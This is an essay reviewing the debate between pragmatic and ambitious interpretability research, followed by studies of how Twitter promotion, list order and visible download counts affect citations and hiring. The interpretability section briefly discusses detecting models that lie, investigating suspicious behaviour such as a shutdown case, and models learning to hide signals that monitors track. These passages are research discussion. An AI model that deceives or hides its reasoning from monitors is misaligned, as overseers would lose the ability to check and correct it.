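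Nanda's first reading list somewhat supports this criticism, since it praises Olah and relies on his teams' work. But people also had better reasons than Olah's reputation to follow the circuits research, because outsiders could check results such as induction heads. Deference might equally explain part of the turn to pragmatism, if researchers changed direction because Nanda had.

In May, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) had made a broader case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI behaves because the field rested on a flawed assumption. They opened by contrasting Amodei's enthusiasm with DeepMind's March announcement, which they described as a decision to deprioritise mechanistic interpretability. In fact, DeepMind had cut back on sparse autoencoders, and its interpretability team carried on.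 Readers who relied on the essay would have thought that a leading laboratory had left the field.

Critics with large audiences also curate. In his comment, Hendrycks recalled leaving interpretability out of "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", his 2021 guide to research problems, because he was sceptical of it. This omission may have influenced newcomers as much as inclusion in Nanda's list of 200 problems did, but it is harder to notice. A leading team's decision to abandon near-complete reverse engineering lends some support to Hendrycks's early scepticism. That decision is weaker evidence against all uses of a model's internals, such as Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5.

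### Whether metrics crowd out understanding

Yogesh, a less prominent critic, made a more specific objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026). When a tool translates a model's activations into ordinary language, the part that writes the description might invent thoughts that the model never had, and the tool could still do well on a proxy task. Yogesh concluded that researchers must commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. A copy of the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum received no comments, whereas the replies to DeepMind's post ran to thousands of words. The difference could reflect the quality of the arguments, but Nanda's prominence must have helped DeepMind's post draw replies.

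DeepMind's team had anticipated some of this, citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. It gave the example of a lie detector that flags only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss a careful liar. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reader's review that broadly endorses the new approach, also identifies this problem as its main risk.

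Yogesh contrasts understanding with metrics too sharply, though. Ambitious researchers also use metrics, and the reconstruction scores that guided autoencoder research turned out to be poor metrics. A proxy task can also test understanding directly. For example, a team that thinks it knows why a model deceives people can predict which small change to the prompt will stop the deception. Researchers using a tool that invents explanations should often get such predictions wrong.

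### Gao's defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, gave the fullest reply within days. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he defended the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, though he acknowledged that it might be impossible. He wrote that he was speaking for himself, and he thanked Nanda for comments on a draft.

Gao compared pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger, by contrast, lets programmers see what the program is doing and notice assumptions they did not know they were making. He also argued that AGI will probably look very different from current models, and that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

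He disputed that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with ones predicted from a written explanation, then measure how much worse the model performs. They can also remove everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing technique scored zero on the strictest measures he could think of, so the field had to use weaker ones. He saw this as room for progress, but admitted that nobody wants to publish a more rigorous result that looks no more impressive than the last one. He proposed that the field value rigour more, which would also require its prominent members to change what they praise.

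Gao's best evidence was his team's research on circuit sparsity, in which they train models with few connections to make their circuits easier to read. A well-known 2022 study had explained how a small language model completes sentences such as the one about Mary and John. Its circuit used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out other components. Gao's team could explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also used a somewhat stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with average values from the model's whole training text rather than from the task alone.

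Gao noted that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team built new models designed to be readable while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing one. He hoped this approach could produce a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. That would be a major scientific result, but it would still leave researchers far from explaining the models companies now use.

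One commenter argued that no human could hold all the detail in a large model, and that if Gao would accept answers that were merely more reliable, his programme might not differ much from the pragmatic one. The same commenter liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue. Another thought that pragmatic methods could achieve less in the long run, because using a signal to improve a model also rewards the model for hiding that signal. Full understanding might be less vulnerable to this problem, which is a good reason to keep some people working on the ambitious goal even if pragmatic methods work better today.

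### What each side did in 2026

The new vocabulary spread quickly. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field published in mid-December, already had a category called "pragmatic interpretability". But the category evidently was not limited to people who had given up ambitious goals. It listed Lee Sharkey, whose research aims to break a model's weights into understandable parts, and Amodei, who had called for an MRI scanner for AI.

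The opposing label, "ambitious interpretability", spread too. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, also from December, treated Nanda and Gao as the two sides of a debate and proposed a third approach. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the 2026 ICML workshop's programme to encourage discussion between the two camps. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's call for papers favoured neither camp and invited theory and new tools as well as applications. By June, a separate workshop had brought statistical physics to ambitious interpretability.

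MATS offers newcomers both pragmatic and more ambitious approaches to interpretability. Nanda runs a pragmatic stream, as does Arthur Conmy, his former scholar, who has since moved from DeepMind to Anthropic. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, Conmy's projects test interpretability tools on safety problems and compare them with baselines. In MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, Sharkey asks applicants for projects informed by his more ambitious programme. His group reports that its method has identified circuits and computations spread across several attention heads, but the group isn't yet sure it has found the right kind of description.

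It is less clear whether funders changed course. The interpretability start-up Goodfire still has ambitious aims. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box, and its *Intentional Design* proposes using interpretability to guide how models learn during training. Goodfire sells this technology, so it has an obvious interest in being optimistic, but it also pays researchers to keep working toward those aims.

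The pragmatic side has the stronger practical record so far. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that DeepMind's interpretability team helped put probes into Google's production systems to detect misuse. The team also developed what it calls model forensics, which means investigating whether suspicious behaviour has a malign cause, as in the shutdown case. It built agents that show safety researchers how a training technique has changed a model, and several projects at DeepMind have used them. It released Gemma Scope 2, a new set of sparse autoencoders and related tools, so the pivot did not end its support for the older line of research.

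The most influential discovery of 2026 may have come from more open-ended work. In July, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compared part of a model's activity to the thoughts that people can consciously report. Anthropic's researchers developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find a small, changing set of unspoken words that name the concepts a model is reasoning with. Nanda and his collaborators soon worked on a version of the lens that gives clearer results in a network's early layers, and on a benchmark of 3,356 questions for tools that read this part of a model's activity. The benchmark fits the pragmatic approach well, but researchers who focused strictly on proxy tasks might have missed the discovery that led to it.

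### Whether the post moved the field

Shah and Farquhar believe that the interpretability team's change of strategy "significantly influenced" research outside DeepMind. They offer no measurements, but the influence is plausible because their wider safety team advised more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years, and Nanda's MATS applicants have an obvious reason to propose pragmatic projects.

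But much of the shift in research began before the post. The main negative results on autoencoders appeared in early 2025. In an earlier post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda had urged people to be more pragmatic about what interpretability could achieve. By July 2025, he had told Wiblin that the most ambitious vision was probably dead. Anthropic had steered Sonnet 4.5 before DeepMind cited that work as an example to follow. Newer systems also gave all researchers more behaviour to investigate, including those who had not read Nanda.

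The post therefore probably changed how researchers describe their disagreement more than what they do. It named both sides, and within three weeks other people were using the names to organise surveys and arguments. It probably influenced choice of topic most among people who worked with Nanda or hoped to.

Researchers could compare papers from the two most recent workshops to check whether the field changed after the post. Submissions to the NeurIPS 2025 workshop were made before the post appeared, while the deadline for the ICML workshop was 8 May 2026, five months after it. With the dates removed from both sets, someone could measure the share of papers that test a method on a safety task against a simple baseline. A higher share in 2026 would show that the field had changed, but not why. Many of the 2026 papers may also have begun before the post, so the authors would need to be asked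 when they started their projects.

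## Whether promotion on Twitter raises citations and careers

Nobody has measured the effect of the endorsements in the interpretability cases. In other fields, researchers have tested a simpler kind of endorsement, Twitter (now X) posts that draw attention to a paper or person. Four such studies seem to disagree. In machine learning, papers that two popular accounts shared had about twice as many citations as similar papers. In the life sciences, tweets made no detectable difference to citations. A team of thoracic surgeons reported a large effect, but an outside analyst could not reproduce it. Economists found that one post could help a job candidate.

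The studies disagree partly because they differ in how papers or people were chosen for promotion. In the last three studies, the researchers chose at random, so the promoted and unpromoted groups should have been equally good on average. In machine learning, the account owners chose what to promote, so the researchers had to correct for the owners' taste afterwards.

### Matched papers in machine learning

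Weissburg and colleagues looked for accounts that regularly posted other people's new preprints to a large audience, and found only two, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK posted 9,171 different papers and Komatsuzaki posted 1,273. Half of the posts appeared within a day of the preprint's release and 95 per cent within a week.

The researchers paired each shared paper with an unshared one, using nine covariates, meaning measured characteristics that might affect citations. The two papers had to match exactly on year, venue and whether they were free to read. They also had to fall in the same broad band on five author measures: the number of authors, the first author's citations and h-index, and the highest citations and h-index among all the authors. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) From the papers that remained,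 the researchers picked the closest in topic, using software that compared titles and abstracts. Every paper was free to read, so only the other eight covariates affected the matching.

Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their matches, a ratio of 1.7. For Komatsuzaki the medians were 31 and 12, a ratio of 2.6. The abstract's "2-3 times higher" therefore overstates the difference for AK. Komatsuzaki's ratio might be higher because the account chose papers more strictly, or because it posted far less and each post got more attention. AK also shared 65 per cent of Komatsuzaki's papers, so many of them had two endorsements.

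### What review scores can and cannot correct

Weissburg and colleagues used conference review scores to test whether the curators had simply picked better papers. In pairs where both papers had public scores, the shared papers did not score significantly higher.

They also used the scores to adjust their estimate. They assumed that a paper's hidden quality affects both its review score and its citations, while a tweet affects only the citations. Any gap in review scores between shared and unshared papers then indicates hidden quality, and they could subtract it:

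effect = (Y₁ − Y₀) − (N₁ − N₀)

Y₁ is the proportion of shared papers whose citations exceed a threshold, such as the median, and N₁ is the proportion whose review scores exceed a threshold. Y₀ and N₀ are the same proportions for the matched papers. For example, if 60 per cent of shared papers and 41 per cent of their matches are in the top half for citations, the gap is 19 percentage points. If 52 per cent and 48 per cent are in the top half for review scores, the adjustment subtracts that 4-point gap and leaves 15 points.

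The percentages in this example are invented, but the researchers did find a 19-point gap before adjustment. The gap was 16 points for the top quarter of papers by citations and 9 points for the top tenth. The adjusted estimates were smaller, but all were above zero.

The adjustment works only if whatever attracted the curators raised review scores as much as it raised citations. Weissburg and colleagues list novelty and hype among the things they could not observe, and the assumption looks weakest for hype. A paper on a fashionable subject can attract a curator's post and hundreds of citations while reviewers give it low scores for weak experiments. Even after the adjustment, the estimated effect of the post would then include citations that the paper would have received anyway because of its subject.

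Scores were also available for only 939 of 7,222 pairs, or 13 per cent. The researchers found no significant difference in citations between these papers and the full set, but this does not show that the other pairs were equally well matched on quality.

Some of the sample pairs the researchers published suggest that the papers shared on Twitter and their matches would interest different numbers of people, even though their topics were close enough for software to pair them. In one pair, the shared paper measures how much of their training data language models memorise, and its match examines why data augmentation (training on altered copies of the data) works so well. In another, the shared paper describes Microsoft's worldwide system for scheduling AI workloads, and its match describes a platform for machine learning on very small devices. The researchers' data on affiliations were also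 too incomplete to match papers by institution, so having an author at a famous institution could explain part of the citation gap.

The adjustment could also remove some of the real effect. The two accounts often posted papers before conferences had made their decisions, so reviewers may have seen the posts and scored those papers more generously. But hype is probably the larger problem. Weissburg and colleagues acknowledged that they could not establish the cause without a randomised trial.

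### Randomly chosen papers in the life sciences

A correlational study in ecology shows why a trial matters. In *Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research*, Peoples, Midway and colleagues (2016) examined 1,599 articles and found that those with more tweets had more citations, but the number of followers those tweets could reach made no significant difference. If tweets raise citations by showing papers to more people, we would expect reach to matter. However, reach and the number of tweets were correlated, so their effects are hard to separate.

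Tweeted papers may be cited more because exciting findings attract both tweets and citations. Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) call this explanation "good papers are good" in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*. The 11 researchers were all popular science communicators, whose average following grew from about 15,000 to 20,000 during the experiment. Each took one journal, and about once a month the coordinator picked five new articles from it at random and told the researcher to tweet about one and stay silent about the other four. The researchers wrote the tweets in their usual style and did not tell their followers about the experiment. After ten rounds, they had 110 tweeted articles and 440 controls.

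In the five journals with download data, people downloaded the tweeted articles 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as often the next day. After that, the difference became inconsistent. Three years later, the tweeted articles averaged 13.4 citations in Google Scholar, 12 per cent more than the controls' 12.0. In Web of Science, a more selective database, they averaged 8.6, 7 per cent more than the controls' 8.0. Neither difference was statistically significant.

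The tweets may still have had an effect. Branch and colleagues calculated that differences of this size would have become significant with about 330 tweeted articles for Google Scholar and 770 for Web of Science. Even experiments of those sizes would miss a real effect that large about half the time, because the observed difference would only just reach significance.

Judging roughly from the reported p-values, the Google Scholar result is compatible with anything from about 10 per cent fewer citations to about a third more. A doubling is therefore very unlikely, but an increase of a fifth is quite possible. Branch and colleagues' conclusion that the scientific literature seems resilient to "attention gaming on social media" is stronger than their data support.

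Chim, Tatarian and colleagues, in *PREreview of Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, asked whether other scientists had tweeted about the control articles. People evidently had, since the controls averaged almost 12 tweets each after three years, compared with 24 for the promoted articles. The experiment therefore measured the added effect of one prominent tweet and any tweets it prompted, rather than the difference between articles that were on Twitter and articles that were not.

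The tweets sent few readers to the articles, so one would expect a small effect. On average, people saw each tweet about 3,000 times and clicked through to the article 18 times. Branch and colleagues note that about half of the followers of large accounts like theirs are members of the public, who rarely write scientific papers. To double an article's 12 citations, two thirds of the people who clicked would have had to cite it, unless many more found it through later tweets.

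### The disputed thoracic surgery trial

The Thoracic Surgery Social Media Network (TSSMN), which promotes articles from leading journals in its specialty, had reported a much larger effect. *Social media improves cardiothoracic surgery literature dissemination* (Luc, Archer and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team divided 112 articles at random into two equal groups. The network's delegates, whose accounts had about 53,000 followers in total, tweeted four articles a day from one group for 14 days. In a second paper, the team reported that after a year the tweeted articles had gained an average of 3.1 citations, compared with 0.7 for the others.

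Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, was the first to question this publicly, in *Intention to Tweet* (2020). He pointed out that the team had not named the source of its citation data and would not share its dataset. He could find tweets for only 23 of the 56 articles in the promoted group. He then rebuilt the dataset from an appendix to the team's earlier paper and published the results in *Tweeting Study Yields No Benefit* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2020). Although the team said it had excluded editorials and reviews, its list contained 16 editorials and 3 reviews.

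Davis counted citations a median of 2.4 years after publication. The tweeted articles averaged 5.5 citations and the controls 4.9. Removing the editorials and reviews reduced the difference from 0.6 to 0.4. Neither difference was significant.

The team replied in a letter to the journal that it stood by its results, that its dataset was its intellectual property, and that citations at 2.4 years could not be compared with citations at one year. Davis (2020), in *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally*, answered that articles do not lose citations over time. The untweeted articles could have caught up, but to narrow the gap from 2.4 citations to 0.6, they would have had to gain 1.8 more citations each than the tweeted articles in little over a year, for no obvious reason. Davis also checked the citations year by year and found no advantage for the tweeted articles in any year. Trevor Branch,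 whose own experiment was still under way, commented that the two sets of results could not both be true.

Three editors of the journal co-wrote the letter, which the journal accepted two days after receiving it. Until the team releases its data, the reported effect should carry very little weight. Davis's reanalysis is weak evidence of no effect, though, because 112 articles are too few to detect a modest one. A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen calculated that the new figures favoured no effect over some effect by about six to one, but the calculation assumed 112 articles in each group instead of 56, so the true odds are lower.

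### Similar estimates from small trials

Branch and colleagues reviewed several earlier trials, and *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* reports a later one. Most found differences of about the same size:

| Field | Articles | Promotion | Difference in citations | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 130 | Journal's blog and small social media accounts | +13% | No |
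| Cardiology | 694 | Tweets, with free access for a day | +12% | Disputed |
| Thoracic surgery, reanalysed | 112 | Tweets from a network of surgeons | +12% | No |
| Headache research | 48 | Press releases, graphics, news and social media | +11% to +19% | In two of three databases |
| Life sciences | 550 | One tweet from a popular scientist | +7% to +12% | No |
| Neurosurgery | 177 | One post from the journal's account | −25% | No |

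The cardiology result is disputed because the original analysis did not account for a few articles attracting far more citations than the rest. The difference is no longer significant once this skew is accounted for. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, a trial of 162 articles, also found no significant difference in citations after one year, when the median article in each group had one citation.

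Five of the six estimates in the table lie between 7 and 19 per cent, which is consistent with a real effect of about 10 per cent that most of the trials were too small to detect. The 10 per cent figure is only an informed guess, because free access and a broad publicity campaign may have raised two of the estimates, and the neurosurgery trial's estimate was in the opposite direction. For an article with 12 citations, a 10 per cent increase is about one extra citation.

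### Economists on the job market

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes*, tested whether an endorsement helps a job candidate. Economists finishing their doctorates apply for jobs at about the same time each year, each with one main paper. Employers interview some of them, invite fewer for campus visits and then make offers. In November 2022 the researchers tweeted about the papers of 519 candidates from an account they had set up for the study. They randomly assigned just under half of the candidates to have an established economist repost the tweet with a comment.

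Eighty economists agreed to take part, with a median of 13,450 followers. Software matched each promoted candidate with the economist whose most cited papers were closest in subject, and the researchers corrected some of the matches by hand. The economists could use a neutral template or their own words, and they posted 88 per cent of the tweets they had been asked to. Later, 417 candidates reported how their search had gone:

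| Outcome | Average without promotion | Average gain with promotion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of the tweet | 899 | 3,970 | 2,940 to 5,000 |
| Interviews | 16.6 | 1.2 | −1.0 to 3.5 |
| Campus visits | 5.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 to 2.0 |
| Job offers | 3.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.9 |

Views rose by 441 per cent and campus visits by about 20 per cent. *Social Media Exposure and Job Outcomes* (Chen, 2022) registered interviews, visits and offers as its main outcomes before the experiment, so the team could not have chosen them after seeing the results. Of these, only the effect on visits was statistically significant by the usual standard. Promoted candidates were also slightly more likely to answer the final survey, and when the researchers allowed for this, the range of possible effects on visits included zero.

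Timing may explain why promotion led to more campus visits without a clear increase in interviews. The economists were asked to post between 28 November and 8 December. Total interview invitations on one widely used recruitment site rose from 199 to 2,931 between those dates, so many employers had probably chosen whom to interview before they could see a post, but they had not yet decided whom to invite to campus.

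Women in the promoted group received 0.9 more offers than other women, a significant difference, while the remaining candidates gained no significant benefit. This does not show that women gained more than men, since the two effects could differ by chance. By the final survey, 92 per cent of each group had a job, and the groups did not differ significantly in salary or satisfaction. Promotion seems to have brought candidates more job offers, but nobody yet knows whether it improved their careers.

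### Reputation and reach

Yan Chen told the University of Michigan's *Can a tweet become a job offer?* (2026) that the team wanted to know whether "attention itself" could affect hiring. The results suggest that attention mattered less than its source. Candidates whose endorsers had above-median citations received 2.1 more campus visits than those with less cited endorsers. Candidates whose endorsers had below-median follower counts received 3.6 more interviews than those with more popular endorsers. The less popular endorsers tweeted about twice a day instead of six times, so each of their posts may have stood out more. Enthusiastic wording made little difference.

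Rousseau (2026), in *Improving the job market in economics (and beyond…)*, suggests that the posts worked by telling employers whose work a candidate's research resembled. A department looking for a young economist like Professor X would otherwise have to work this out from hundreds of applications.

These comparisons are less reliable than the main experiment because the researchers matched endorsers to candidates by topic rather than at random. Candidates with highly cited endorsers therefore worked on different subjects from the others. If those subjects had more vacancies that year, these candidates would have received more visits whoever had endorsed them.

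### Why the results differ

The results of the experiments in economics and the life sciences may be consistent. Campus visits rose by about 20 per cent in the economics experiment, and a 20 per cent rise in citations is well within the uncertainty of Branch and colleagues' result. An effect of the same size could be significant in one experiment and not in the other because citations vary so much from article to article.

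There are also good reasons to expect promotion on Twitter to affect hiring more than citations. A department has a few weeks to choose whom to invite from a short list, so a small piece of information can change the decision. Researchers usually cite a paper months or years after a tweet about it. By then they will have searched the literature for their own article and may have found the paper anyway.

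Tweets could matter more in machine learning, partly because the field moves faster. Nearly all the articles in Branch and colleagues' experiment had no citations in their first few months. Machine-learning researchers publish much faster, so someone who sees a preprint on its first day may be able to use it in a paper they are already writing. They also have far more papers to choose from, which makes recommendations more useful. AK and Komatsuzaki had many more followers than the accounts in earlier studies, and followers of accounts devoted to new preprints are probably more likely to write papers than followers of a popular biologist.

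However, machine learning is both the fastest of the four fields and the only one without a randomised experiment, so the evidence cannot separate the effect of speed from the curators' skill at choosing papers. Two studies that tried to remove this selection effect without a trial found smaller effects. In *Twitter and citations*, Onder, Schweitzer and colleagues estimated that at least one tweet raises an economics paper's citations by 16 to 25 per cent. An abstract by Julian Nyarko and David Pozen, in The Faculty Lounge's *Law Professors Benefit From Social Media* (2025), reports that joining Twitter raised law professors' citations by 22 per cent a year. That figure covers more than the effect of a single endorsement, since professors who join can also promote their own work and meet possible readers.

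A post by AK or Komatsuzaki therefore probably raises a paper's citations, perhaps by more than the roughly 10 per cent suggested by the small trials, but by much less than the 70 and 160 per cent gaps between shared papers and their matches. AK could measure the effect fairly easily by posting a random half of the papers that seemed suitable. The account averaged about 155 papers a month, so at half that rate it would pass 770 posted papers in about ten months.

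### What carries over to interpretability

Interpretability, like machine learning, moves fast and relies on preprints. In Times Higher Education's *Social media posts about research ‘fail to boost citations’* (2024), Melissa Márquez, one of Branch's co-authors, concluded that scientists use social media mainly "for distributing information rather than for discovering new scientific findings" in their own areas. Neel Nanda, however, often hears about papers because people share them on Twitter. If other interpretability researchers also find papers this way, a post could affect citations more than it did in ecology.

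The field's small size could make promotion more or less effective. A well-known researcher's post can reach a large share of the few hundred people who might cite an interpretability paper. But in a field this small, many of them would have heard of the paper anyway, so the post might have less effect than the size of its audience suggests.

Nanda also differs from AK, who posted about five papers a day across all of machine learning. Nanda is closer to the endorsers in the economics experiment, established specialists who commented on work near their own. If reputation matters more than reach, his recommendation of an unknown researcher could affect hiring even if few people see it. It could matter more than the economists' posts did, because software had assigned them the candidates they promoted. A mentor has usually worked with a former student for months, so an employer would be right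 to give the mentor's praise more weight.

None of the trials tested the kind of repeated endorsement newcomers encounter in Nanda's network. The headache trial, which used many channels at once, comes closest, but it included only 48 articles and its promotion lacked the authority of a supervisor's advice.

Critics of the economics experiment argued that helping some candidates at random must harm others, because jobs are limited. The researchers replied that many positions go unfilled each year, so better information can produce more matches. Reading time is harder to increase than the number of filled positions, so endorsement may add no citations overall, but it can still change which papers receive them.

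None of the four studies measured choice of topic, the outcome that matters most for a research agenda. Hiring is closer to this than citations are, because a field will do more research on a topic if the people who study it get more of the jobs. But Qiu and colleagues did not examine whether promotion changed which subjects employers hired for, or what the candidates worked on afterwards. In a doctoral thesis, Streyczek (2026) found that using Twitter changed which topics economists chose, though using Twitter differs from being endorsed on it.

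## Place on a list and visible popularity

A Twitter post about a paper draws attention to it and also shows that somebody thinks it is worth reading. Other researchers have come closer to isolating the effect of attention by studying cases in which only the presentation of the work differed. A paper's place in an email or on a web page affected how many people later cited it, even when that place was random. In a related experiment with music, showing people what others had chosen made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict.

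### First place in a weekly email

Every Monday the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails a list of its new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. In 2013 and 2014 the list averaged about 20 papers. NBER staff checked each submission, for instance to confirm that the authors had disclosed their funding, and a database then gave it the next free number. The email listed the papers in numerical order.

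The order of papers in the email was close to random. Authors could not aim for first place because they could not predict how long the checks would take, and the employee who compiled the email said that no author had ever asked about the order. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, found no significant link between a paper's position and either its number of authors or whether one of them had already written a highly cited working paper. Position did depend on the day of submission and the length of the delay, but neither predicted citations.

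The researchers compared papers from the same week with the equation

ln(1 + y) = α + βF + γX + ρ + ε

where y is a paper's views, downloads or citations, F is 1 for the first paper on the list and 0 for the rest, and X stands for other characteristics of the paper. Each week has its own constant, ρ, which removes differences between busy and quiet weeks, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. They estimated the effects of last place, and of each step down the list, in the same way:

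| | Average per paper | First place | Last place | Each place further down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views of the paper's page | 921 | +33% | +10% | −1.0% |
| Downloads | 195 | +29% | +17% | −0.9% |
| Citations | 13.6 | +27% | +10% (not significant) | +0.7% (not significant) |

Being listed second brought no significant gain on any measure. In the abstract of a 2015 draft, Feenberg and colleagues said that being listed last also increased citations, although that result was not significant.

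These percentages are differences in logarithms. The exact gains for first place are slightly larger, at about 39, 34 and 31 per cent. The citation estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 1 to 69 per cent. For an average paper, first place meant about 350 more views and four more citations. The tweets in Branch and colleagues' experiment led to only 18 visits each, which may be why the tweets' effect on citations was much harder to detect.

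Views declined down the list, but the drop after first place was much larger than the later ones. The decline should have been gradual if readers had slowly grown tired or had stopped once they had found enough to read. Feenberg and colleagues think the best explanation is skimming, where people look at the most prominent entries until a new email or a colleague interrupts them. They point out that the first paper's advantage was larger on long lists and smaller in July and August, when academics are probably less busy. This is weak evidence, because both differences are well within the margin of error.

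Expertise reduced the effect of list position only slightly. First place raised views by about 28 per cent among subscribers with university addresses, compared with 34 per cent among all subscribers. The true effect may be larger, because about half of the subscribers received only papers on topics they had selected. A paper in fifth place on the full list could have been first on theirs.

### Chance and self-promotion on arXiv

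The preprint server arXiv also announces new papers in a list every weekday. In the early 2000s it listed them roughly in order of arrival, starting from a deadline of 4 p.m. in New York. Many authors therefore submitted just after the deadline to try for first place. In astrophysics, the first ten minutes after the deadline brought five times as many submissions as any ten-minute period outside the half hour from 4:00 to 4:30.

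Dietrich (2007), in *The Importance of Being First*, found that astrophysics papers listed first averaged 90 citations, twice as many as papers in places 10 to 40. Readers might have noticed the top papers more, or authors might have timed their best submissions to get a top place. American astronomers, whose papers were already more highly cited, might also have taken more of the top places because the submission deadline fell within their working hours. Dietrich ruled out geography as the main cause because papers by Europeans also gained from a high place, although their authors usually had to submit late in the evening to get one.

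His averages covered only well-cited papers. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) calculated that he had left out at least three quarters of the papers listed first, so a typical paper may have gained less from that position.

Submission times made it possible to separate authors' efforts from readers' attention. An author who submitted within minutes of the deadline was probably aiming for the top of the list. A paper that arrived hours later could still reach the top if few people had submitted before it or administrators had removed an earlier paper. Its author had not tried to promote it, so any advantage over papers further down should come from its place.

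arXiv's staff recovered these times from the server's logs, and Dietrich (2008) used them to compare papers by authors in the Americas. Papers in the top three places averaged 34.4 citations if they had arrived within five minutes of the deadline and 26.2 if they had arrived more than an hour and a half after it. Papers in places 26 to 30 averaged 22.0. Being seen first therefore accounted for about 4 of the 12 extra citations, and the authors' choice of which papers to rush for the other 8.

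Haque and Ginsparg repeated the comparison with medians instead of averages, and added two branches of high-energy physics. Some of these figures come from their follow-up, *Last but not Least* (2010):

| Median citations | Submitted just after the deadline | Near the top by chance | Lower on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 20 | 12 | 9 |
| High-energy physics, theory | 15 | 11 | 8 |
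| High-energy physics, phenomenology | 20 | 12 | 7 |

In the astrophysics row, "near the top" means the top three places. In the other two rows it means first place, and the early papers are also those in first place.

Authors who rushed to reach the top of the list generally judged their own work correctly, as their papers received many more citations than papers that got there by luck. But reaching the top by luck still raised median citations by 33 to 71 per cent. Some of this gain may have come from quiet days, when a late paper was more likely to reach the top and every paper on the list had fewer competitors.

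The order of one day's list could matter years later, even though arXiv's archive did not preserve it. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that the top papers' extra readers produced a few early citations, which led other authors to the same papers. Download records fit this explanation. Astrophysics papers that reached the top six places by chance had a median of 88 early downloads, compared with 73 for papers in places 10 to 40.

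Papers at the end of the list also had an advantage. In phenomenology, those in last place had a median of 12 citations, compared with 6 for those in the middle. Haque and Ginsparg suspected that some readers began paying attention again as they neared the end. Other readers used a web page that showed each day's papers in reverse order. Only about a fifth of the high-energy physicists who read the listings on the web used that page, compared with about 85 per cent of the computer scientists. A computer science paper submitted right after the deadline would therefore have appeared at the bottom of the day's list for most of these computer scientists.

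### Eight versions of the same music chart

Readers could not learn what other people thought of a paper from its place in these lists, as they can from download counts, votes and citation totals. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested the effect of such information by building a music website, Music Lab. The 14,341 participants, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked.

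The website assigned visitors at random to one of nine groups. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight, which the researchers called worlds, people also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. In the first experiment, every visitor saw the songs in a different random order. In the second, each world listed its most downloaded songs first.

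The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / 2S

where mᵢ is song i's share of all downloads and S is the number of songs. G is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if one song has all the downloads. They measured how unpredictable a song's success was by taking the difference between its shares in two worlds and averaging this over every pair of worlds. For example, if a song had 10 per cent of downloads in one world, 2 per cent in another and 3 per cent in another, the differences would be 8, 7 and 1 points, and the average about 5.

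Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give the main results for the eight worlds:

| | Random order | Sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Visitors who played a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

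In both experiments, success was more unequal in every world than in the group that saw no counts. That group's Gini coefficient was 0.19 in the second experiment. Success also varied more from world to world than between random halves of that group. Sorting the songs by popularity made success about 50 per cent more unpredictable, although the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Sorting also moved popular songs to the top of the page, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the counts and how much from position.

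A song's appeal still affected how well it did. The researchers measured appeal by the song's share of downloads among people who saw no download counts. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Salganik and Watts later repeated the sorted version with 2,930 people who were older and came from more countries. Inequality was about the same, but success seemed more predictable. These participants played about twice as many songs each, so good songs were probably less likely to escape notice. But the repeat had only two worlds, which is very few for measuring unpredictability. If playing more songs does explain the difference, early favourites should matter less in a research field where people read widely.

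### Why one history is not enough

Within any single world, the winning song would have seemed to deserve its success. Its fans could have credited a good chorus, and that world's download figures could not have disproved them. Salganik and Watts give the example of Harry Potter, which eight publishers rejected. A fan can say the book succeeded because it was what people wanted, but finding out whether luck played a part would require rerunning history several times from the day of its release. Music Lab did this on a small scale. Its worlds had the same songs and similar visitors, so large differences between them must have come from chance early choices that later visitors copied.

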